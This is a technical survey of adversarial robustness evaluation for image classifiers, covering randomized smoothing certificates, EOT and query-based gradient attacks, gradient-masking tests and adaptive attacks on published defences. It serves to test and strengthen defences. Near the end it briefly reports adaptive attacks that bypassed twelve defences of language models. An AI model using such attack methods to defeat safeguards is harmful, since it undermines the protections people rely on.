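The proof looks for the base model that would lose votes fastest. Suppose an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some points become more likely while others become less likely. The points whose probability rises most, relative to what it was, are those furthest along the direction of $\delta$. A base model that gave 90% of the original cloud the winning label would therefore lose the most votes if it placed all its other labels there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For this worst case, the winning share after the move is

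$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower the share from 90% to about 68% at worst, and one of length 0.32 can lower it to one half. A base model with a flat boundary reaches this worst case, so no larger radius can be certified from $p$ alone. Every other base model with the same original share keeps at least as many votes. For a linear base model, smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary.

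The worst-case formula means $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share can fall by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The certified radius is a margin divided by a limit on its slope, as in the CLEVER score, but here the limit follows from the noise distribution, while CLEVER estimates it from sampled gradients. The proof makes no assumption about the base model and the procedure computes no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the radius.

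### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which must be the one in use. It gives no minimum distance for the base model. In the previous section's sine example, the base model's label changed within 0.006 of the input. Its score is positive over 73% of each wave, and noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ covers many waves, so 73% of the noisy copies vote for the original label. The certified radius is

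$$0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.73) \approx 0.09,$$

about 16 times the distance at which the base model fails. A base model could even mislabel the original image without affecting the certificate, because a single point has no weight in the vote. A developer who certifies the smoothed model and then runs the base model once per image, to save time, has no guarantee.

A single noisy prediction is not enough either. If the winning label has 90% of the votes, one noisy copy gets a different label 10% of the time, even with no attacker.

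Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate also does not establish that the label is correct. A confidently wrong model may have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated limit.

### Sampling and confidence

No one can compute the exact vote share of a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

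1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on its true share that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as $p$ and report $R$. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new copies because the most common label in a small sample may be ahead partly by chance. The 99.9% applies to each image separately, so around ten radii could be too large in a test of 10,000 images.

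With fewer samples, the lower bound drops and the radius shrinks. The table shows this for $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Samples in the second step | Radius if 90% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.307 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.95 |
| Exact share known | 0.320 | no limit |

The last column is the largest radius the procedure can report, even for a model that gives every input the same label. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 220,000 samples, all given the same label. If certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero at some radius, the cause may therefore be the sample size and not the model.

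Recent papers often use fewer samples than Cohen and colleagues did. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 in the second step for CIFAR-10, and the baselines in *RRISE* (2026) use between 500 and 10,000. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting without a certificate needs fewer samples. With 100 samples it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to decide. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may bring the vote close to even. The exact smoothed label then stays the same, but the sampled procedure often abstains.

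A smoothing certificate requires only an estimate of the vote share, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is the same in any dimension. Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need exponentially more samples as dimension grows, since nearly all samples miss the adversarial examples. This objection is sound when noise is used to find faults in the base model, but it does not apply to the certificate, which does not depend on finding adversarial examples.

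### The cost in accuracy

The base model has to recognise very noisy images, which usually requires training on them. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), three standard smoothing methods certified only 10% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 when the base model had ordinary training. That is little better than guessing among ten classes. When the base model was trained on noisy images, the same methods certified between 56% and 70%.

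More noise allows larger radii but removes detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade-off, with the best noise level for each radius:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unmodified images | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

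These radii are small for images of this size. A perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. If an attacker may change every value, a radius of 0.5 covers only changes of up to a third of a level per value, far below the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of four levels.

Smoothing still reduces accuracy in 2026. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a published model and measured 78.67% accuracy for the smoothed labels, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95%. *CEAR* (2026) found that certified accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew for every method it tested, though more slowly when training used a range of noise levels.

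*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that its method certifies 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 78.4% at 2.0, compared with 69.8% and 43.7% for the best standard method it tested. The new method is also nearly ten times faster, because it calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network instead of relying on sampled votes alone. Its radii therefore depend on how well that approximation predicts the votes. A network with masked gradients could look stable under a linear approximation even though its sampled labels vary, a problem that counting votes avoids.

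### Attacking a model that uses random noise

For an attacker, averaging over noise is often the correct calculation. Some defences add fresh noise at every prediction. *DIGN* (2026) describes the attacker's position against such a model: they may know its weights and the distribution of its noise, but must choose one perturbation before the model draws the noise. The perturbation has to work for most draws, so the attacker maximises the expected loss,

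$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\, L(x + \delta, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for the model's random choices. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker runs the model several times on the current image, averages the gradients and moves in the average direction. Athalye and colleagues used it against defences with stochastic gradients.

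Averaging quickly reduces the error in noisy gradients. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, a single noisy gradient pointed about 70 degrees away from the true one, the average of 10 about 41 degrees away, and the average of 100 about 16 degrees away. An attack with many steps also averages over its steps, so it can succeed with fewer draws per step.

An evaluator who attacks a randomised defence with one gradient per step may report robustness that disappears when the attack averages several gradients per step. The smoothed gradient is not a distortion here, because the model under attack uses the noise itself.

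### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker can also add their own noise to the queries sent to a model that uses none. For random vectors $u_i$, they compute

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i.$$

When the $u_i$ are Gaussian, the expected value is the gradient of the smoothed loss, by the output formula in the previous section. SPSA, the attack used to check the CURE networks, works similarly but uses random signs instead of Gaussian values.

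This estimate can work on surfaces where ordinary gradients fail. On Goodfellow's staircase, where sampled gradients are all zero, the outputs of two queries 0.02 apart differ by five or six steps of 1/255. The average slope is then 0.98 or 1.18, close to the true trend of 1. Queries only 0.001 apart usually land on the same step and give a slope of zero, but if they straddle an edge, the slope is 3.9. The queries must therefore be further apart than the width of a step.

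The same advantage holds on jagged surfaces. Even an average of 50 gradients was unreliable on the rippled margin $d + 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,d)$, but two queries 0.02 apart give a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 because the ripple changes each output by at most 0.001.

The drawback is that accurate estimates need many queries. For a linear loss with 3,072 inputs, an estimate from 100 pairs of queries points about 80 degrees away from the true gradient, and reducing that angle to 45 degrees takes about 3,000 pairs. An attack can still make progress over many steps with the 100-pair estimate, because moving along it raises the loss about ten times as fast as moving in a typical random direction.

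### When averaging helps an attack

The result depends first on how large the noise is relative to the perturbation limit. Suppose an attacker can move the input of the sine example by at most 0.01. The label changes at −0.0058, so the attacker must move left. With noise of $\sigma = 0.005$, the average of 50 gradients is about 31, with a sampling error of 1.2, and it almost always gives the correct direction. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the average is all sampling error, so half the time the attacker moves right. In that direction the label does not change until 0.031, which is beyond the limit.

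Smoothing can also fail when there is too little noise. On the rippled margin, a single gradient often has the wrong sign, but averaging gradients over noise that spans several ripples recovers the correct direction. An attacker cannot tell from one average gradient whether the noise level suits the model, so it makes sense to try several levels, starting well below the perturbation limit.

Rossolini's experiments offer a partial test on real networks. At each step, the DN attack averages ten gradients, measured at noisy points as far from the original image as the current perturbation. MI-FGSM has the same number of steps, step size and momentum, but adds no noise. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, DN succeeded on 99.0% of images on the ResNet-50 and MI-FGSM on 99.9%. On a vision transformer, DN succeeded on 78.2% and MI-FGSM on 95.5%, although DN computed ten times as many gradients.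 PGN, which adds noise at each step but also penalises curvature, succeeded on 97.7%, so noise does not always lower the success rate. Rossolini designed DN to find wide regions of error, so its lower success rate on the transformer does not indicate that the transformer is robust.

The evaluator should judge an attack by the label the deployed model gives to the perturbed input. If the base model is deployed, the evaluator should run it on that input without noise. A changed label within the perturbation limit proves that an adversarial example exists, even if the gradient estimate used to find it was rough. If the deployed model takes a vote over noisy copies, the evaluator has to count the votes at the perturbed input instead. In the sine example, moving the input to −0.01 changes the base model's label, but 73% of the noisy copies there still get the original label.

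## Testing whether a gradient-based figure can be trusted

The scale of the logits, a software error or curvature can make a gradient-based figure misleading, and an attack used to check the figure can fail because its search is weak. No single test detects all of these problems. The procedure below starts with the tests that need the least computation, and their results help in choosing the attacks.

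1. State the function, the norm, the input range and the numerical precision, and for a smoothed gradient also σ and the number of samples. The figure fails here if nobody else could recompute it, or if the norm is not the dual of the attacker's.
2. Divide the logits by 10 and by 100, and halve and double σ. If the order of the models changes although their labels do not, the figure depends on an arbitrary setting.
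3. Compare the gradient with finite differences at several step sizes. Disagreement at every small step points to a software error.
4. Measure local linearity out to the attacker's limit. If the function changes far more or far less than its tangent predicts, the first-order distance is unreliable.
5. Run iterative, transfer and query-based attacks, with more steps and larger limits each time. A warning sign is an attack without the model's gradients that beats one with them.
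6. Build an attack for the specific model, aimed at whatever component might disrupt the gradients. Masking shows up as a large drop in accuracy below the standard attacks.
7. Rank the models by the figure and by the strongest attack on each. The pairs in opposite order need another look.

The second step can matter even for a network with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that rounding produced zero gradients in two ordinarily trained networks that classify marks on ballots. A modified version of Croce and Hein's scale-free attack loss overcame the problem.

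### What a finite-difference check can exclude

A finite difference estimates a slope from the function's values alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a step $\eta$, the central difference of the loss is

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

A finite-difference estimate of the slope of the loss $L$ at input $x$ along a direction $v$ should be close to $v\cdot\nabla L(x)$ when the step is small. The estimate does not use the backward pass, so it can expose errors there, such as the missing guidance in the code for diffusion purifiers.

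If the gradient and the central difference agree at small steps but not at larger ones, the gradient is correct but applies only very close to the input. For the rippled margin $d + 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,d)$, the gradient at $d = 0$ is 11. The central difference is 10.98 at a step of 0.00001, 0.46 at 0.001 and 0.95 at 0.01, and only the last is close to the overall slope of 1. On Goodfellow's staircase, the gradient and the central differences at small steps are usually both zero.

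Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used such a check to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then through an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Training makes the filters' gradients point in different directions, so an attack on one filter works poorly on the others.

Guesmi and Shafique compared a vision transformer's loss gradients with central differences along ten random directions per image. The gradients had a median $\ell_2$ length of 1.67. The median mismatch was 0.0056 at a step of 0.01, 0.0077 at 0.001 and 0.0048 at 0.0001. They concluded that the gradients were informative and unmasked.

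But slopes along random directions are tiny in any case. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for this transformer, has 150,528 values. A gradient of length 1.67 then has a typical slope along a random direction of

$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0043.$$

The mismatch is therefore at least as large as the slope it is used to check. A gradient of the same length in an unrelated direction would typically give a mismatch of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0043$, or about 0.006.

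Nine in ten of the measured gradient lengths lay between 0.44 and 5.72, so the gradients had neither vanished nor exploded. To check their direction as well, one should step along the gradient, where the expected slope is the full 1.67, and report the mismatch as a percentage of that slope.

Even a perfect match would cover only a small part of the attacker's range, because the longest step was 0.01 and a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6. Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss and found it smooth, but the plot extends only about 0.012 units each way along two random directions.

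DRIFT's attack results depend heavily on how many gradients the attack averages at each step (expectation over transformation). At the 4/255 limit, the transformer's accuracy was 57.6% with 5 gradients, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. It was still falling at 20, but the main results use 5. An attacker could get the exact mean without sampling by averaging one gradient from each of the four filters. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.

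### Measuring local linearity

A correct gradient can still predict the loss poorly at the distances an attacker uses. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Slope*, measure this by dividing the predicted rise in loss by the actual rise after one attack step $\delta$ of size $\eta$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\eta\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_q}{L(x+\delta) - L(x)}.$$

The numerator uses the dual of the attacker's norm. A value of 1 means the loss rose exactly as much as the tangent predicted. A value between 0 and 1 means it rose more than predicted, and a negative value means it fell.

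In the examples Pintor and colleagues plot, a defensively distilled network scored 0.000 with the cross-entropy loss but 1.003 with a loss on the logits, so the metric detected the saturated softmax. A network that keeps only the most active units in each layer, which makes its loss change abruptly, scored −0.002. An adversarially trained network scored 1.188 and an ordinary one 0.260. The ordinary network is easy to attack, so a score far from 1 does not by itself indicate masking.

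Pintor and colleagues describe a score of 1 or more as ideal, but a very large score is also a failure, because the loss then rose much less than predicted. Take the loss curve $12\,t\,(1-t)$ used earlier to illustrate catastrophic overfitting, where $t$ is the fraction of the limit that the attack has used. Its score is

$$S = \frac{12t}{12t(1-t)} = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

The predicted rise divided by the actual rise is 1.5 at a third of the limit and 10 at nine tenths. It has no finite value at the full limit, where the loss has not risen at all. Pintor and colleagues' largest $\ell_\infty$ step was 0.01, about a third of the usual limit of 8/255, so their test would probably have passed such a network. The inverse, actual rise divided by predicted rise, is easier to use. In this example it falls steadily from 1 to 0, and a few images with almost no rise cannot dominate its average.

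Gomes proposes three other measures. The FGSM–PGD cosine similarity compares the perturbation from one large step with the perturbation from a ten-step attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(x,y),\ \delta_{\text{PGD}}(x,y)\big)\right].$$

PGD collinearity compares each step of the attack with the next. For an attack with $I$ steps $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(I)}$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\big(p^{(i)}, p^{(i+1)}\big)\right].$$

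A cosine near 1 means that the first gradient gives a good direction for the whole attack. Two unrelated directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero.

The linearization error uses the logit $z_c$ of the predicted class and its tangent $\hat z_c$ at the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat z_c(x+\delta) - z_c(x+\delta)|}{|z_c(x+\delta)|}\right].$$

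The relative linearization error is zero for a linear model and does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. However, it can change when a constant is added to them. Adding 100 to every logit usually shrinks the error by enlarging the denominator, even though every probability and label stays the same. Dividing the linearization error of the logit margin by the margin at the image avoids this problem.

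### The procedure on three networks

Gomes's study is a student report from ETH Zurich that still contains drafting notes such as "should I remove this paragraph?". Its results need some caution, but it reports gradient norms, linearity measures and attack results for the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table compares an undefended network, one trained on PGD examples and one trained on FGSM examples that suffered catastrophic overfitting. All attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

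| Measure | Undefended | PGD-trained | Overfitted FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, training images | 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 0.1124 |
| AutoAttack accuracy, training images | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Gradient norm, test images | 0.254 | 0.020 | 0.397 |
| FGSM–PGD cosine, test images | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| PGD collinearity, test images | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Linearization error, test images | 5.35 | 0.43 | 3.37 |
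| FGSM accuracy, test images | 3% | 35% | 73% |
| PGD accuracy, test images | 0% | 29.5% | 0% |
| SPSA accuracy, test images | 12% | 39% | 2% |
| AutoAttack accuracy, test images | 0% | 27.5% | 0% |

The undefended network's gradient norm is about fifty times smaller than the PGD-trained network's on training images, but twelve times larger on test images. AutoAttack fools the undefended network every time, so someone who computed only the norm on training images would choose the wrong model.

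The first step of the procedure reveals two problems with Gomes's figures. Gomes took the $\ell_2$ norm of the cross-entropy gradient, computed without noise, but the dual norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker is the $\ell_1$ norm. The figures also lack logit margins, so they don't provide an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

The second step probably explains the reversal. The undefended network classified all the training images correctly, so the factor $1 - p_y$ in the loss gradient was probably tiny for those images. It misclassified 18.5% of the test images, where that factor is much larger. If those errors accounted for the whole test average, their mean gradient length was about 1.4. With similar slopes on the training images, an average gradient length of 0.0001 would require $1 - p_y$ to be about 0.00007. Gomes did not rescale the logits, which would have tested this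 explanation directly.

Gomes reports no finite differences. But PGD brought both fragile networks to 0%, so their computed gradients were good enough to guide an attack.

The PGD-trained network scores clearly better on the linearity measures, but these measures do not distinguish masking from ordinary fragility. A second undefended network, trained for 100 epochs, had an FGSM–PGD cosine of 0.064 and a collinearity of 0.038, both slightly below the overfitted network's, but PGD fooled it on every image. Low values are a reason to distrust single-step attacks on either kind of network.

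Only the attacks reveal the overfitted network's failure. Its accuracy is 73% under FGSM but falls to zero under PGD, and even SPSA, which is query-based, leaves only 2%. For the PGD-trained network, each stronger gradient attack lowers accuracy a little further, and SPSA lowers it less than any of them, as expected when the gradients are useful. A purpose-built attack could still lower this network's 27.5% accuracy, but accuracy on the other two is already zero.

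The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that Gomes attacked about 200 images per network. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

Gomes recommends the cosine similarity and the collinearity because both correlate strongly with the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy. That correlation is partly a result of how they are defined, since both measure how far the first gradient step departs from a longer attack. The linearization error did badly on training images, where its two lowest values were for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, two published training methods that Gomes had identified as masking gradients.

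### What the path of an attack reveals

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule questions whether the geometry of an attack's path indicates robustness at all. Durgule trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, one with adversarial examples up to an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 and the other up to 0.2. Under 20-step PGD at a limit of 0.2, the first kept 8.4% accuracy and the second 68.2%. Yet the loss rose along very similar curves during the attack, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440.

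The comparison is weaker than it looks because Durgule presents the loss curves at a limit of 0.1, where the two networks had almost the same accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%) and similar curves would be expected. Curves at 0.2, where the networks' accuracy differs, would show whether the loss also differs.

The gradient directions are more informative. The average cosine between gradients at the first attack step was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Gomes's collinearity measure would therefore give reason to suspect the network trained at 0.2, which has the higher robust accuracy. That suspicion may be right, because Durgule used only PGD and the network's 68.2% robust accuracy may be too high. A query-based or transfer attack would help test this.

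Durgule found that the number of attack steps before the label changes separated the networks best. But the share of images that keep their label after the last step is the accuracy under that attack, so a masked gradient would inflate it in the same way.

### The obfuscation checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that often accompany obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
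- Black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, succeed more often than white-box attacks, which use its gradients.
- Attacks with no size limit fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger perturbation limit does not increase the success rate.

Each of these five signs is good evidence that an attack is failing. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, for example, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any remaining accuracy must come from a fault in the search. But a model can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues themselves warned.

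*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network and learns its strength. Its inventors reported that it showed none of the five behaviours. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

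The noise had made robustness look about 16 points higher than it was, although the attack still partly worked. The checklist misses such cases because it is designed to detect large failures, and here adversarial training had made the underlying network partly robust. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the tests but note that this may still miss some kinds of obfuscation.

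Gomes's results include a similar case without random noise. The Feature Scatter network kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, and an attack with no size limit reduced its accuracy to 0%, so it would pass or nearly pass those checks. But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39%. The only other warning sign was that doubling the size limit lowered its PGD accuracy by just 6 points, compared with 21.5 points for the PGD-trained network.

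Researchers still use the checklist to support claims that a defence is sound. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence for three expected properties and treats the results as evidence against gradient obfuscation.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires similar checks to pass before making any robustness claim. An attack with a very large limit must succeed, SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD, PGD must beat a random perturbation, and the loss must not fall as the limit grows. All 50 test cases passed.

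Blocking a claim after a failed check is sensible, but these checks are weak. Each covers only one example per case. The last check also cannot fail, because its curve keeps the best perturbation found at any smaller limit. In the paper's separate PGD runs at each limit, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 distinct cases. A fall shows that the run at the larger limit missed a perturbation already found at a smaller one, so evaluators should check the separate runs.

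### Building an attack for the model

Standard attacks do not take a particular defence into account. An evaluator who knows how the defence works can remove or replace the component that disrupts the gradients, create adversarial examples using the modified model, and test them on the complete model.

The defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" processes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers of the network using an operation called CrossMax. It looked convincing because its accuracy stayed high under AutoAttack and because unlimited attacks produced recognisable features of the target class, as they often do with robust models.

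According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, two existing tests would have revealed the defense's gradient masking. One is a plot of the loss over a plane through the image, with one axis towards an adversarial example and the other perpendicular to it. The loss surface was full of spikes. Holding the random noise fixed made it much smoother but left a local minimum, and averaging over the noise revealed a steadier trend. Unlike DRIFT's plot, this one included a direction that matters to an attacker.

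The other is a unit test that Zimmermann and colleagues devised for attacks. The tester replaces the model's last layer and retrains it so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should then succeed every time. The attack originally used to evaluate the defence succeeded on only 60% of inputs, so it missed adversarial examples known to exist.

The evaluation then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 images from each data set at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

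| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. None of the techniques was new, so the original evaluation could have used them all.

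Attacks also need checking. An earlier version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, because each stage measured its limit from the previous stage's output. The corrected version saves the adversarial images and uses a separate program to test them against the original images and the complete defence. Any evaluator can run this check, which helps avoid overstating or understating how well an attack works.

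Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found extreme gradient masking in models that are deterministic and fully differentiable. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, using adversarial examples, a very low learning rate and at most one pass through the data. They also tested a version that picks one of three such models at random for each prediction. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 classifiers at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

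| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD with 50 steps | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 70% (including Square) |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with finite-difference gradients | 5% | 64% |
| PGD that ignores the front end when computing gradients | 0% | 3% |

The last attack is Athalye and colleagues' backward-pass approximation, which works here because the front end barely changes the image.

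For a single model, the checklist gives a clear warning, since the Square Attack almost always succeeds and PGD almost always fails. Choosing a model at random for each query removes that warning, because a query-based attack compares outputs from successive queries, which now come from different models. Even with a random choice among three ordinary classifiers, the Square Attack left accuracy at 76%, while PGD reduced it to 2%. A failed query-based attack on a randomised model is therefore weak evidence that its gradients are sound.

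Boytsov and colleagues also checked a larger version for numerical faults. They found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10–30% of the values were small, as in the ordinary model. The masking therefore did not come from vanishing gradients, and checking gradient sizes for such faults would not have revealed it.

The most extreme result came from adding front ends to classifiers that already had some adversarial training. A model that chose at random among three of these kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% against adversarial examples made on the classifier without its front end. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomised model, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. The version of AutoAttack that it recommends also contains only gradient attacks.

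Similar problems affect language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers introducing them had reported success rates near zero.

### Comparing rankings

A gradient-based figure used to choose between models should rank them in the same order as the strongest attacks do. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this agreement. It is the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

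Talluri reports a $\tau$ of at least 0.81 between AutoAttack and a fast screening score based on a network's internal features. Without ties, that would still leave up to about one pair of models in ten in the wrong order. A high $\tau$ is also less reassuring if the misordered pairs all involve the same few models.

Gomes's study includes 11 published defences, which form 55 pairs. The defences can be ranked by gradient norm, smallest first, and by AutoAttack accuracy, highest first. On test images, the two rankings agree on 42 pairs and disagree on 7, with 6 ties, so $\tau$ is 0.64. On training images, they agree on 37 and disagree on 17, with one tie, and $\tau$ drops to 0.36.

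Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation account for most of the change. They have the two largest gradient norms of the 11 defences on test images, but the two smallest on training images. Of the 17 pairs in the wrong order on training images, 13 include at least one of them. An evaluator should therefore list the wrongly ordered pairs as well as reporting $\tau$, and build specific attacks for any model that appears in many of them.

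The attack ranking needs the same scrutiny. Boytsov and colleagues' defense, which chooses randomly among three front-end models, has 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would rank far above Gomes's PGD-trained network, at 27.5%. Its accuracy is only 18.2% on the transferred examples, which reverses the order. If the evaluator uses the same standard attack for every model, a masked model can rank too high in both the gradient-based ranking and the attack ranking, and the two will agree.
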